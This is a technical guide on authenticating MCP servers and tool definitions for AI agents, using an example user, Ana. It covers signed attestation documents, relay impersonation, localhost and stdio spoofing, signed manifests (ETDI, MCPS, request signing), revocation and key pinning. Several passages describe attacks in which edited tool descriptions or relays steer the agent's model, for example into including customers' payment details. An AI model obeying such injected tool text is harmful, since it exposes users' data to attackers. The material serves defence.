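  "id": "example.tickets.support",
  "publisher": "tickets-example",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "restricted",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.tickets.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "tickets-example-2026",
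  "signature": "..."
}
```

`id` is a stable name for the server. `clearance` is the highest sensitivity of data that the agent may send to the server, on a scale shared with the client. `netAllowedHosts` is an optional list of the hosts for which the document is valid. The signature uses Ed25519 and covers a canonical form of all the other fields.

The signer creates the signature offline, so the private key never has to be on the server, where an intruder might steal it. But this also means the server proves nothing by presenting the document, because it only hands out a file.

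The client goes through its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document has the right format and lists `mcp-server` among its capabilities.
2. It contains a signature and the name of a signing key.
3. That key is in the client's trust root, a local list of the public keys whose signatures it accepts.
4. The key hasn't expired, and the trust root allows it to vouch for the stated clearance.
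5. The signature is valid.
6. The clearance is high enough for the intended call.
7. If the document lists hosts, the host in the server's URL is one of them.

The fourth check prevents someone with a valid but less trusted key from declaring their own server fit for secret data. The strict version of Enclawed also locks the trust root after loading it, so nothing can add a key through the program's normal functions while it runs. Metere assumes that the user's machine is trustworthy, which excludes attacks where a process running as the same user replaces the keys or the program beforehand.

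The strict version refuses a server that fails a check. The open version warns and lets the host application decide whether to continue. That is currently a serious weakness because, as Metere acknowledges, public MCP servers don't publish these documents. An impostor can therefore publish none instead of forging them, and the user sees the same warning that the genuine server would have caused.

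For Google's servers, mcp-attested can skip the document and rely instead on a locally signed extension, which registers the server's address and the tools that the agent may call there. Enclawed refuses calls to any address without such an entry, so the entries serve as an organisation's list of permitted servers. Today, that list is probably better than the signed document at detecting an edited URL, provided that the attacker can't edit the list as well.

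Metere reports that all 48 of the component's tests pass, including 12 invalid documents that the program rejected at the expected step. In a larger test, the program rejected all 14,378 different forged documents produced by a language model. The large number adds little, because the model couldn't create a valid signature without the private key. The test mostly shows that odd input didn't make the program skip a check.

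The handwritten tests were more useful because they showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine document from the wrong host. A live test with Google's Gmail server checked which tools the agent could call, but not the signed document, because Google doesn't publish one. All these results are Metere's own.

The design also predates the July 2026 revision of MCP by nearly two months. That revision removed the `initialize` handshake, and one of the design's two ways to deliver the document uses the reply to that handshake. The other, a fixed web address, still works.

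### Can a relay copy the signed document?

Suppose the attacker runs a relay at `tickets-help.example` and has changed Ana's entry to that address. He downloads the ticket company's signed document and publishes an exact copy on his own server. An imitation server could do the same. Whether the client accepts the copy under the seven checks depends on details that are easy to overlook:

| Situation | Result | Reason |
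|---|---|---|
| The document has no host list | Accepted | The signature is genuine, and nothing connects the document to an address |
| The document lists `mcp.tickets.example` | Rejected | The URL contains a different host |
| The attacker adds his own host to the list | Rejected | He has changed the signed text |
| The entry has `http://mcp.tickets.example/`, and the attacker controls the network | Accepted | The check compares the host in the URL and doesn't require a certificate |
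| The attacker points the entry to a different approved server | Accepted, if its clearance is high enough | No check compares `id` with the server Ana expects |

Whether copying works depends on the host list, but Metere only recommends including one. The sample document in his paper has no host list, and software that follows his specification must accept a document whose list is empty. He says that such documents rely on mutual TLS within a closed network. Ana's laptop isn't on such a network, so her client should reject any document without a host list.

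With the list in place and `https` required, the relay fails because the signed document gives the genuine host name and TLS shows whether the other end has a key for it. An attacker who controls another approved server, perhaps a neglected one in another department, can still impersonate the ticket server unless the client also requires the entry called `tickets` to lead to the `id` `example.tickets.support`. The list that contains this rule could also contain the host name, so the signed document may add little for Ana. Its main benefit comes at a larger scale, where a trusted signer can vouch for many servers without each company checking every address.

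The document also has no expiry date of its own, so a copy stays valid until the signing key expires, or indefinitely if the trust root sets no end date for the key. Metere lists shorter validity and a way to revoke keys as future work.

A stronger design would tie the statement to the particular TLS connection, most simply by including a hash of the server's TLS public key in the signed document. The client then checks the hash against the key the server used in the handshake. The relay can't present the genuine certificate, because it can't sign with the genuine private key, and its own key doesn't match the hash. This works even if the attacker has obtained a valid certificate for `mcp.tickets.example`. In mcp-attested, adding the hash would require a new version of the document, because clients ignore unknown fields and leave them out of the signed text.

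Alternatively, the server can hold an identity key and prove during the connection that it has the key. The client sends a random number *n*, and the server signs it with the key. By itself, this doesn't stop a relay, which can forward *n* to the genuine server and return the signature. Ana's client would learn only that the machine it is talking to can reach the genuine server.

The signature therefore has to cover the connection as well. In a technique known as channel binding, both ends of a TLS connection use its secrets to derive a value unique to that connection. Ana's client and the relay derive *x*, while the relay and the genuine server derive *y*. The genuine server signs *n* together with *y*, but Ana's client checks for a signature over *n* and *x*. The relay can't get the server to sign *x*, and in TLS 1.3 it can't make the two values equal, because each depends on the whole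 handshake.

Such a proof is valid for only one connection, so the client has to repeat it for each new connection and complete it before sending the access token. The proof also fails when the client connects through an honest gateway, because a gateway terminates the client's TLS connection just as an attacker's relay does. A company that uses a gateway has to set up its clients to expect the gateway's proof, and have the gateway check the ticket company's server.

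### Which program is "notes"?

Local servers need a different kind of proof. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places a local stdio server inside the host application's trust boundary, whereas an HTTP server needs the protections of an ordinary web service. This describes the design accurately but assumes that the client started the right program.

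One advantage of the stdio transport is that Ana's client starts the server itself and holds the other end of its input and output, so another program can't take over the connection by listening at an address. The identity of "notes" depends on which files the operating system ran.

There are more of these files than her entry lists. On macOS and Linux, `npx` is normally a JavaScript file. After finding it, the system looks for `node`, the program that runs JavaScript, and `npx` then uses `node` again to run the notes package. An attacker who replaces `npx`, `node` or the package can receive Ana's calls. Using the full path to `npx` doesn't prevent this if her account can write to the folder that contains it, as it often can. For example, the popular version manager nvm installs both `node` and `npx` in the user's home directory.

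The replacement can take effect during a session, because clients should restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Model Context Protocol notes that the client can resend lost requests to the new process, so a false server started this way may receive an unfinished request. A client that checks the program has to do so at every launch, including automatic ones.

When a user installs a server with one click, the Model Context Protocol requires the client to show the full, exact command and ask for approval. This helps the user notice a strange command, but not whether the file it runs has been replaced.

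Code signing on macOS lets a developer sign a program file with a certificate from Apple that identifies the developer's team. The system can then detect changes to the signed code, and another program can check that the signature comes from a particular team. The team check is needed because Macs with Apple's own processors require a signature on all native programs but accept ad hoc signatures, which identify no developer.

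If "notes" were a single signed application, Ana's client could store the expected team and program identifiers outside the entry and refuse any program that doesn't match. The client would also have to prevent the program from being swapped between the check and the launch, for example by checking the process after it starts but before sending it anything.

For the "notes" entry, the signature would cover `node` but not the package. A malicious package runs under the same signed `node` as the genuine one, so the client has to identify the package another way, such as by its hash.

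### Who is listening on localhost?

Some local servers run independently and accept HTTP connections at an address such as `http://localhost:8931/`. Only the port number distinguishes one of these servers from another, and it doesn't prove which program is listening, because the first program to listen on a free port usually gets it. If a malicious program starts before the genuine server when Ana logs in, it receives her client's calls, and the genuine server fails to start or picks another port.

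The attacker doesn't need access to Ana's account for this. On Linux and macOS, any user of the machine can run a program that listens on a free port above 1023, and strict permissions on Ana's configuration file don't prevent that.

The name `localhost` gives an attacker another way to impersonate a server, because it commonly refers to both `127.0.0.1` and its IPv6 equivalent, `::1`. Model Context Protocol recommends that local servers listen only on `127.0.0.1`. A false server can then listen on `::1` at the same port, and a client that tries `::1` first will reach it even while the genuine server is running normally. Writing `127.0.0.1` instead of `localhost` in the entry prevents this.

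The Model Context Protocol also recommends that local HTTP servers require an authorization token. The token keeps other programs from calling the genuine server, but it doesn't identify the server to Ana's client. If a false server has taken the port, the client sends it the token, and the attacker can then use that token with the genuine server.

TLS could identify the local server, but no public authority will issue a certificate for `localhost` because, as Let's Encrypt's *Certificates for localhost* explains, nobody uniquely owns the name. Developers have tried to get around this by registering an ordinary domain name that resolves to `127.0.0.1` and including its certificate and private key in their application. Everyone who downloads the application, including attackers, then has the key, and the authority must revoke the certificate when it learns that the key is exposed.

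Ana can instead create her own certificate for `localhost` and tell her machine to trust it, as Let's Encrypt recommends for local development. If only her account can read the private key, another user's program can't impersonate the server, but a program running under her account still can because it can read the key. She should trust a certificate for this one name rather than install a local certificate authority, because anyone who stole the authority's key could also issue certificates for `mcp.tickets.example` that her machine would trust.

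A Unix domain socket is a connection point that uses no port and appears as a file, so folder permissions determine who can create or replace it. According to Model Context Protocol, the stdio transport's message format also works over these sockets, but a client needs custom support for them.

On Linux, a program connected to a Unix domain socket can use the `SO_PEERCRED` option to get the other side's user ID and process number from the kernel. Ordinary programs can't falsify the answer, because the kernel records it when the server starts to listen. The user ID shows which account the server runs under, but not which program it is. The process number doesn't reliably identify the program either, because Linux reuses these numbers and almost every JavaScript server would show up as `node`.

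macOS offers a more specific check for programs that communicate through XPC, Apple's own system for connecting processes. A client can require the other side to have a particular code signature before it accepts any messages. MCP's standard transports don't use XPC, so a developer would have to build this in.

| What the client checks | What this proves | Can a same-user process pass? |
|---|---|---|
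| Full path of a program | Which file the client starts | Yes, if Ana's account can replace the file |
| Code signature from an expected developer | Who signed the program, and that it is unchanged | Yes, if the signed program runs other people's scripts |
| Port on localhost | Nothing about the server | Yes, and so can another user's process |
| Own certificate for `localhost` | The server can use the private key | Yes, if Ana's account can read the key |
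| User ID on a Unix domain socket | Which account the server runs under | Yes, if the server runs under Ana's account |

The user ID becomes much more useful if the notes server runs under its own account. Ana's client can then require that account's ID, which a malicious package running as Ana can't produce. This works only if the package also can't edit the client or the stored ID. If Ana keeps the simpler stdio setup, her best option is to install `node` and a fixed copy of the notes package in a folder that only an administrator can change, and start both by their full paths.

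## Signing tool manifests

Ana's client can receive false tool definitions even from the genuine ticket server. TLS protects the definitions on the way to her computer, but an intruder on the server, or on a gateway in front of it, can rewrite them before they leave. The ticket company can make such changes detectable by listing the server's tool definitions in a document, called a tool manifest, and signing it with a key that it keeps on another machine.

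MCP has no standard way to sign tool definitions. In May 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 36 accepted or final proposals, none of which adds signatures, and the July revision didn't add them either. For now, a publisher and a client developer have to agree on a signing method themselves.

### A signed manifest for "tickets"

Suppose the ticket server offers two tools, `get_ticket` and `reply_to_ticket`. The company signs their definitions as follows:

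1. It lists both definitions, sorted by name, with every field that the client or the model will use.
2. It adds the server's identity, a version number, an expiry date and the name of the signing key.
3. It puts the whole document in canonical form.
4. It computes a hash of that text.
5. It signs the hash with its private key.
6. It publishes the manifest and the signature at a fixed address.

After the second step, the manifest looks like this:

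```json
{
  "server": "https://mcp.tickets.example/",
  "version": 7,
  "expires": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z",
  "keyId": "tickets-2026",
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "get_ticket",
      "description": "Show the state of a support ticket.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"number": {"type": "integer"}},
        "required": ["number"]
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "reply_to_ticket",
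      "description": "Send a reply to the customer.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "number": {"type": "integer"},
          "text": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["number", "text"]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The canonical form is a single line, shown here with line breaks to make it readable:

```text
{"expires":"2027-01-31T00:00:00Z","keyId":"tickets-2026",
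"server":"https://mcp.tickets.example/","tools":[
{"description":"Show the state of a support ticket.",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"integer"}},
"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_ticket"},
{"description":"Send a reply to the customer.",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"integer"},
"text":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number","text"],
"type":"object"},"name":"reply_to_ticket"}],"version":7}
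```

A local server such as "notes" has no URL, so its manifest would give the package name and version as its identity.

A single signature over the whole tool list no longer matches if an attacker removes `get_ticket` or combines one tool from version 7 with another from version 6. If each tool were signed separately, the remaining definitions would still pass.

Signing a manifest is less convenient for a server that offers different tools to different users. The company can sign the complete list and let the client accept any part of it, but the client can't detect a missing tool. Or the server can sign a new list for each user, but it needs access to the private key, which an intruder on the server could also use.

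### Why both sides need the same canonical form

The short Python function that hashed Ana's server entry worked because the same program stored and checked the hash. With a signed manifest, the company might sign using a JavaScript program while Ana's client, written in another language, checks the signature. If the two programs write the same number or character differently, the hashes differ and the client rejects a genuine manifest.

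Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, give rules to prevent this. The document, also known as RFC 8785, is informational and not an internet standard, but other designs can refer to it. Like the form that Ana's client used for her server entry, it drops optional spaces, sorts the fields and keeps the order of lists. It also sets these rules:

- Numbers follow JavaScript's rules, so `1.0` becomes `1`.
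- Characters have one permitted spelling, and the final text uses the UTF-8 encoding.
- No object may contain the same field name twice.

The rule against duplicate names also prevents an attack. Suppose an attacker inserts a second `description` before the genuine one. JSON parsers differ in which duplicate they keep. If the program that checks the signature keeps the last, it verifies the genuine text and accepts the manifest. If the host then reads the same file with a parser that keeps the first, the model gets the attacker's description. A client should reject duplicates and pass on the data it verified instead of rereading the file.

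The format stores numbers with limited precision, so two different integers above about nine quadrillion can end up as the same text. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing integers this large as strings.

The scheme also doesn't convert visually identical text to a single form. An "é" can be encoded as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two encodings give different hashes. This difference can't make a forged description pass, but a program that changes one encoding to the other between signing and checking will invalidate a genuine signature.

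### What the client checks

Before the first connection, Ana's trust store needs a record for the entry `tickets`. It contains the expected URL, the company's public key, the highest manifest version accepted so far, and a note that this server must have a signed manifest. The client then does the following before the model sees any definition:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects it if it has duplicate names, missing fields or the wrong types.
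2. It takes the public key for `tickets` from the trust store, never from the manifest or the server.
3. It computes the canonical form and its hash, and verifies the signature.
4. It checks that the manifest names the expected server and that this is the server in the URL, that the manifest hasn't expired, and that its version is no lower than the highest one accepted.
5. It compares the manifest with the tool list that the server sends. If they agree, it gives the host the definitions and records the version.

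If any check fails, the client stops and gives the model none of the new definitions. Three attacks show why each part is necessary.

In the first, an intruder edits the description of `reply_to_ticket` to instruct the model to include the customer's payment details. If he edits it in the manifest, the hash changes and the signature check fails in the third step. If he edits only the server's tool list, the comparison with the manifest fails in the fifth step. Either way, the client rejects the list and reports which tool changed. It shouldn't offer Ana a button to accept the new text, because she can't tell a forgery from a mistake by the company.

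In the second case, the intruder replays version 6. Suppose that version had a `reply_to_ticket` tool that could also attach internal files, and the company removed this option because attackers were abusing it. The old signature is still valid because the company did sign that text, but Ana's client rejects the old manifest because 6 is lower than 7.

A newly installed client has no record of version 7, so it would accept version 6 until version 6 expires. An attacker can also withhold version 8 from Ana and keep sending version 7. Only the expiry date limits how long this works, and a shorter lifetime requires the company to use its private key more often. If the company signs once a week and each manifest expires after seven days, the attacker has at most about a week.

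In the third case, the intruder removes the manifest and its signature and sends an ordinary tool list. Most MCP servers don't sign anything, so a client without a record for this server can't detect that a signed manifest is missing. Ana's client can, because its trust store lists `tickets` as requiring one. It rejects the list, as it would if the signature were invalid.

### ETDI

In *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that providers sign each tool definition separately. The signed definition includes the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. A client must verify the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is invalid or missing, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or refuse to run it, depending on its policy.

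Their simplified client code shows how much depends on that policy. When a definition has an older version number than the approved one, the code logs a warning, and a comment leaves the developer to decide whether to allow or block it. The code then stores the older version as the approved one. If a developer copied the code without adding a rule, the client would accept version 6 after approving version 7 and lose its record of the earlier approval.

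The code also asks the user to approve again when the content has changed but the version number hasn't. Since the signature is valid, someone with the provider's key must have signed two different texts under one number. That is either an error or a sign of a stolen key, so rejecting the definition is safer than asking Ana to approve it.

In a second form of ETDI, an OAuth identity provider, which is a service that confirms the identity of users or programs, issues a signed token with the tool's identifier and version. The client then needs a list of trusted identity providers instead of a key for every tool provider, and an identity provider can revoke a tool's credentials centrally. But a token with only the identifier and version doesn't protect the tool's description. A false server could send the genuine token with an altered description under the same version, so the token should also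 contain a hash of the tool's definition.

Bhatt and colleagues assume that the user and the host application are honest. They published code to show that the design is feasible, but they report no measurements of the design's speed or its success against attacks.

### MCPS

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) specifies signatures for both tool definitions and messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Sharif marked it as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's entry for the first version, from March 2026, lists no publication stream or responsible director. At that point it was one person's proposal, and no IETF group had adopted it.

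Sharif also has a commercial interest in the proposal. In an application to an open-source security foundation, he lists CyberSecAI Ltd as his organisation and links to software packages and a website for MCPS. This interest makes independent testing more important, though it doesn't make the design wrong.

In MCPS, an organisation called a trust authority issues each participant a "passport", a signed document that connects the participant's public key with its web address. A tool's author signs the tool's name, description and input schema, and can include the address of the server allowed to offer it. Sharif explains that the signature has to cover the description because attackers who want to influence the model mostly change that field and leave the schema alone.

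These signatures don't cover the full tool object, although the August 2026 version, numbered 01, says they do. An MCP tool can also have an output schema and annotations, such as a hint that it only reads data, and the signatures cover neither. A false server could add that hint to `reply_to_ticket` without invalidating the signature. If Ana's client skips the approval prompt for tools with this hint, it would send replies without asking her.

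Similarly, an attacker can reuse an old definition, because the signed text has no version number or expiry date. The signing time and the passport's identifier accompany the signature but aren't part of the signed text, so an attacker can change them. The passport's expiry limits the use of old signatures, but if the author gets a new passport for the same key, an attacker can attach the new identifier to an old definition and its old signature. A client that has stored the previous hash will detect a change but can't tell which definition is newer, and a new client won't detect anything.

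MCPS has both sides sign a record of their opening messages to guard against the removal of signatures. This detects an attacker who changes what one side offered while both still use MCPS. It doesn't help if the attacker removes every mention of MCPS in both directions, because then neither side starts the exchange. In that case, Ana's protection depends on the minimum trust level her client requires. MCPS has five trust levels, from 0 to 4, and requires signed tool definitions only at levels 3 and 4. A client with a lower minimum can accept unsigned definitions, and one with no minimum can continue without any MCPS checks.

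The opening exchange also depends on the `initialize` handshake, which MCP had removed a month before Sharif's August version. Servers that support only the current MCP revision would need another way to agree to use MCPS.

Signed messages protect a server's answers, which a signed manifest can't do. If the ticket server signs its answer to Ana's question about ticket 4182, a relay can't change the answer without making the signature invalid. Each message also contains a random number and the time, so the receiver can reject repeated or old messages. By default, the receiver accepts messages up to five minutes old, plus one minute for inaccurate clocks. The relay can still read every message, because MCPS leaves encryption to TLS.

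### A manifest that is one tool request

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifest" differently, to mean a record of a single tool request, such as Ana's request for ticket 4182. The record contains the information visible to the user, the details needed to run the tool, and a timestamp.

Their system sits between the model and the tools. When the model requests a tool, the system writes the record, puts it in canonical form and checks it against a policy, which might allow `get_ticket` but forbid deleting a ticket. If the request complies, the system has its hash signed by a hardware security module, a device that can use a private key without releasing it. The system then verifies the signature, adds the request to a log and runs the tool. It rejects a request that fails any check.

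| Design | Signed content | Holder of the private key | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Each tool definition, with its version and permissions | The tool's provider, or an identity provider in the OAuth form | Signature, and whether the version or content has changed since approval |
| MCPS | Each tool definition's main fields, and every message | The tool's author for definitions, each end of the connection for messages | Signature, passport, address, and whether the definition has changed |
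| Request signing | Each tool request, with a timestamp | A hardware module on the agent's side | Policy, timestamp and signature |

Ana can't tell from request signing which server will receive the request. If an attacker has redirected her `tickets` entry, the system signs a legitimate request and the relay receives it. But if the genuine ticket server also checked the signature, the relay couldn't change the text of a reply on the way.

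Prompt injection can succeed despite signing. If an injected instruction leads the model to make a request that the policy allows, the system will sign it. Protection then depends on the policy, because the signature only shows that nobody changed the request after signing.

### Why did some bad requests pass?

Jamshidi and colleagues tested their system with batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests, using GPT 5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the abstract, they report a verification time of at most 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices, which are small computers near the place where the data are used, and a rejection rate above 98.7% for bad manifests. Four further tests imitated particular uses:

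| Use | Fault in the request | Rejected | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Old request sent again after it expired | 99.2% | 3.8 ms |
| Finance | Request for more access than allowed | 98.7% | 4.1 ms |
| Document search | Altered tool identifier and metadata | 99.4% | 4.5 ms |
| Several cooperating agents | Hidden or inconsistent metadata | 98.9% | 4.8 ms |

The times are short enough that Ana wouldn't notice them while waiting for a model's answer. The rejection rates are harder to understand. All of these checks are deterministic, so a program that compares a date with a time limit or verifies a signature should reject every expired or altered request.

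The problem is clearest in the document search test, where about six in every thousand altered requests passed. If someone changes the tool identifier after signing, the signature no longer matches. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate that a forgery succeeds with a probability of at most 2^−λ, where λ measures the strength of the signature. At a typical value of 128, a forgery should practically never succeed.

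Timing can explain some of the failures with expired requests. In the paper's formula, the chance of a successful replay is at most the timing uncertainty divided by the request's validity period. With the 300-second period used in one of the paper's examples, a failure rate of 0.8% would fit a timing error of 2.4 seconds, which is possible if two machines' clocks disagree. But clocks don't affect whether a signature matches an altered identifier.

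The other explanations are less reassuring. The test program may have altered some requests before the system signed them, so their signatures were valid and only the policy could have stopped those requests. Some changes may have produced harmless requests that the test still counted as bad. Or the system may have accepted requests when a check crashed or took too long. The paper doesn't establish which of these happened.

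The system may be better than its 98.7% rejection rate indicates if the test mislabelled some requests. But if one kind of alteration always gets through, that rate would be badly misleading for a defender, because an attacker who finds that alteration will succeed every time.

Jamshidi and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time. The complete system accepted 0.8% of bad requests, compared with 18.7% without signatures and 11.4% without the time check. Both changes are in the expected direction. Without canonical form the rate rose to 6.7%, which is surprising because inconsistent text should mainly cause the system to reject good requests. This result suggests a problem in the program or the test.

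Revocation also caused problems. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, regardless of batch size. In the largest batch, more than 7,400 errors involved a revoked key, and the paper attributes many of the failures to delays in propagating the revocation across the system. If most of the failed requests were genuine, an agent using this system would lose a substantial share of its calls.

The claim that the system scales well rests partly on a near-perfect straight line between requests submitted and requests processed, but any system that processes all its requests would produce such a line. The list of experimental settings still contains placeholders such as "Specify actual value" and doesn't identify the computer, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same edge device.

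The threat model excludes compromised runtimes, where an attacker controls the software that runs the model. It also excludes insiders, malicious verification servers, dishonest auditors and keys stolen from the hardware module. The measured rates therefore don't apply when a process running under Ana's user account has replaced her client. Such a process could skip the checks or ask for signatures on its own requests.

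### Getting the right key

A client can verify the ticket company's signature only if it has the company's real public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest delivering keys with the host application, through a trusted registry, or through certificates issued by an authority. Each option requires the client to trust another party. If the keys come with Ana's client, its developer has to add every provider's key and release an update whenever one changes. A registry can change keys faster, but whoever controls it can replace the ticket company's key with an attacker's. With certificates, the client needs only the keys of a few authorities, but it depends on them to check carefully that each certificate names the key's real owner.

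An administrator at a company with a few important servers can get each key from the provider's documentation and add it to the protected list that holds the expected host names. The list should match each key to one server, so that the calendar server's provider can't sign a manifest for `tickets`.

MCPS lets any organisation run its own trust authority, which can permit others to issue passports. The client follows the chain of signatures from a server's passport to an authority in its trust store, through at most five intermediate passports. This avoids dependence on one central company, but the original problem remains because someone still has to decide which authorities belong in the trust store. Sharif also describes the loss of an authority's key as catastrophic.

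### When someone steals the signing key

A thief with the ticket company's private key can sign a manifest with any descriptions he likes. If he also controls the server or a gateway in front of it, every check on Ana's computer succeeds. The company then has to revoke the key by telling clients to stop accepting it, and give them a new public key.

Clients must receive that message by a route that the thief can't block or forge. If the old key alone could approve its replacement, the thief could approve their own key. The company therefore needs either a second key for approving replacements, which it stores offline and rarely uses, or an authority or administrator who can confirm the change.

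A thief can sign a manifest with version 1,000,000, after which Ana's client would reject the company's genuine version 8 as too old. When the client accepts a new key through the protected route, it should therefore also start a new version count for that key.

The client also has to reject everything signed with the old key, including legitimate manifests. It can't make an exception for manifests dated before the theft, because the thief can write any date. The company therefore signs its current definitions again with the new key.

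In MCPS, a trust authority can publish a signed list of revoked passports or answer queries about a single passport. The server can't choose which service the client checks, because an attacker would name one that always reports the passport as valid. By default, clients renew the list every 300 seconds. Clients that use revocation but can't reach the service must reject the passport once their stored answer is too old. This means an attacker who can block the service can stop Ana's agent from working, but if clients accepted the passport instead, a thief could keep using a revoked key by blocking the connection.

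Revocation checks are compulsory only at level 4. At level 3, where signed tool definitions become compulsory, they are off by default. Without them, a stolen key remains useful until the passport expires, and the sample passports in Sharif's draft are valid for about six months. Anyone who relies on MCPS at level 3 should turn on revocation checks or use passports with much shorter validity periods.

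### Public logs of signed manifests

Revocation helps only after the company has discovered the theft. A transparency log can help the company discover it. The log is a public list that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without others noticing. Certificate authorities already record web certificates in such logs.

If the ticket company used such a log, it would submit each new manifest and publish a proof that the log contains it. Ana's client would refuse any manifest without a proof. A thief would then have to add his false manifest to the log, where the company could see it. The company would need a program that watches the log for manifests in its name and raises an alarm when it finds one the company didn't sign.

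The proof is short because the log uses a Merkle tree. The operator first computes a hash of every manifest. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the root. With four manifests, the calculation is:

```text
A = H(manifest 1)      B = H(manifest 2)
C = H(manifest 3)      D = H(manifest 4)

E = H(A, B)            F = H(C, D)
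root = H(E, F)
```

To prove that manifest 3 is in the log, the operator sends D and E. Ana's client computes C from the manifest, then F from C and D, then the root from E and F. If the result equals the published root, the manifest is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with 50,000 entries needs about 16 hashes.

The operator could still show Ana a different log from the one it shows the company. Her log would contain the false manifest and have its own valid root. To detect this, clients and independent observers have to compare the roots they receive. A log also doesn't stop the first attack, because the thief may use the false manifest for some hours before the company reacts.

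None of the three designs includes a public log of tool definitions. Jamshidi and colleagues log individual requests for later audits, but those entries can contain private information, such as a customer's ticket number, so a company wouldn't want to publish them. The paper also describes the log both as a Merkle tree and as a chain in which each new root combines the previous root with one new entry. A chain also makes changes detectable, but it doesn't give the short proofs that the paper claims for the tree.

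### A valid signature on a false server

A signature on a manifest shows that someone with the private key approved the tool definitions, but not that the program behind them does what they describe. The publisher of the false Postmark server could have signed an honest description of a tool that sends email, then added code that sent a hidden copy of each message, without changing the definition or the signature.

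Bhatt and colleagues give a similar example of why ETDI is needed. A tool called "Daily Wallpaper" at first only changes the desktop picture, but weeks later its provider makes it search the user's documents for financial information. The provider keeps the same version number to avoid a new approval. ETDI requires a new version for such a change, but the client can't see the code on the provider's server, so a dishonest provider can ignore the rule.

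They propose to fix this by including a hash of the tool's interface specification in the signed definition. This detects changes to the inputs and outputs the provider documents, but not the search for financial documents if the tool accepts the same inputs and returns the same outputs as before. To catch that, someone has to inspect the code or watch what the program does. Sharif accepts this limit for MCPS and warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

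A signature also doesn't show that Ana has reached the server she wanted. If an attacker changes her entry to `https://tickets-help.example/`, he can copy the two genuine definitions, put his own address in the manifest and sign it with his own key. The signature is valid, the address matches and the manifest is new. Ana's client rejects it only if the trust store links `tickets` to the ticket company's key. A client that checks only whether a trusted publisher signed the manifest will accept it once the attacker becomes a trusted publisher, perhaps by publishing a harmless server first.

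If an attacker copies the company's manifest unchanged, comparing the manifest with the URL stops the attack, as the host list does in mcp-attested. The client still needs proof, during the connection, that the server holds the right private key.

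## Pinning keys, packages and tool definitions

Most tool servers publish no signed manifest. Ana's client can still detect a change to a server by storing a key or hash, called a pin, when she accepts the server and requiring the same value later. A matching pin shows only that something has stayed the same, so Ana still has to make sure she pins the right thing.

### Three things to pin

After Ana has accepted both servers, her trust store might contain these records:

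```json
{
  "tickets": {
    "url": "https://mcp.tickets.example/",
    "serverKeys": ["sha256:3f9a...", "sha256:b07c..."],
    "toolsHash": "sha256:91de..."
  },
  "notes": {
    "package": "@example/notes-server@2.3.1",
    "packageDigest": "sha512:c2e8...",
    "toolsHash": "sha256:5a44..."
  }
}
```

`serverKeys` holds hashes of the ticket server's public key and of a backup key. During every TLS handshake, the client checks the server's key against these hashes, after the ordinary certificate checks and before it sends Ana's token. This detects an attacker who has a valid certificate for either his own domain or the genuine name. Pinning the key is better than pinning the certificate because the company can keep the same key when it renews the certificate.

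The client has to store the key pin under the entry's name, `tickets`. If it stored the pin under the host name, an attacker could change the URL to a host that has no pin. A plain `http` address provides no key, and the client has to treat that as a mismatch too.

`packageDigest` is a hash of the archive for one release of the notes package. Registries publish these digests. For example, PyPI's *mcp-scan* page lists a SHA-256 value for the version 0.4.3 release file. The installer hashes the downloaded file and stops if the result differs from the pinned digest.

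Since npm doesn't let publishers replace a version, the digest adds little for the notes package unless the registry or a company's mirror serves the wrong file. It helps more with the package's dependencies, whose versions Ana never chose. A lock file lists the exact version and digest of each. The `npx` command in her entry can't include a digest, so she has to install from the lock file with `npm ci` and have the entry start the installed copy. The installed files should still be in a folder that only an administrator can change, because the digest covers only the archive.

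`toolsHash` covers the complete tool definitions in canonical form, including the annotations and output schemas that MCPS leaves unsigned. The client records the hash when Ana approves the definitions and compares it with the hash of each tool list the server sends, which can happen while the agent is working. In *MCP Security*, the newsletter author kayssel describes a notification that lets a server supply new definitions without a new approval.

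The client has to compare the hash before the model sees the definitions because, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explained, a server can influence the model through its tool descriptions before anyone calls a tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had recommended three weeks earlier that the client check a description's hash before running the tool, which is too late to prevent this.

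### A relay with genuine tool definitions

Suppose an attacker has changed Ana's tickets entry to the address of his relay, `https://tickets-help.example/`. When her client requests the tool list, the relay fetches it from the genuine ticket server and forwards it unchanged, so the hash of the definitions matches the pinned value. If this were Ana's only pin, her token and every ticket would pass through the relay.

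The key pin stops the relay earlier. The relay has to use its own key, whose hash isn't in `serverKeys`, so Ana's client closes the connection before it sends the token or asks for any tools.

Other substitutions give different results:

| Substitution | Server key | Package digest | Tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay in front of "tickets" | Mismatch | Not used | Match |
| Intruder on the genuine ticket server edits a description | Match | Not used | Mismatch |
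| Intruder on the genuine ticket server changes only what a tool does | Match | Not used | Match |
| Malicious release of the notes package with the same tools | Not used | Mismatch | Match |
| Notes package that changes a description at its second start | Not used | Match | Mismatch |

No pin on Ana's computer detects an intruder who changes only what a ticket tool does.

### The first connection

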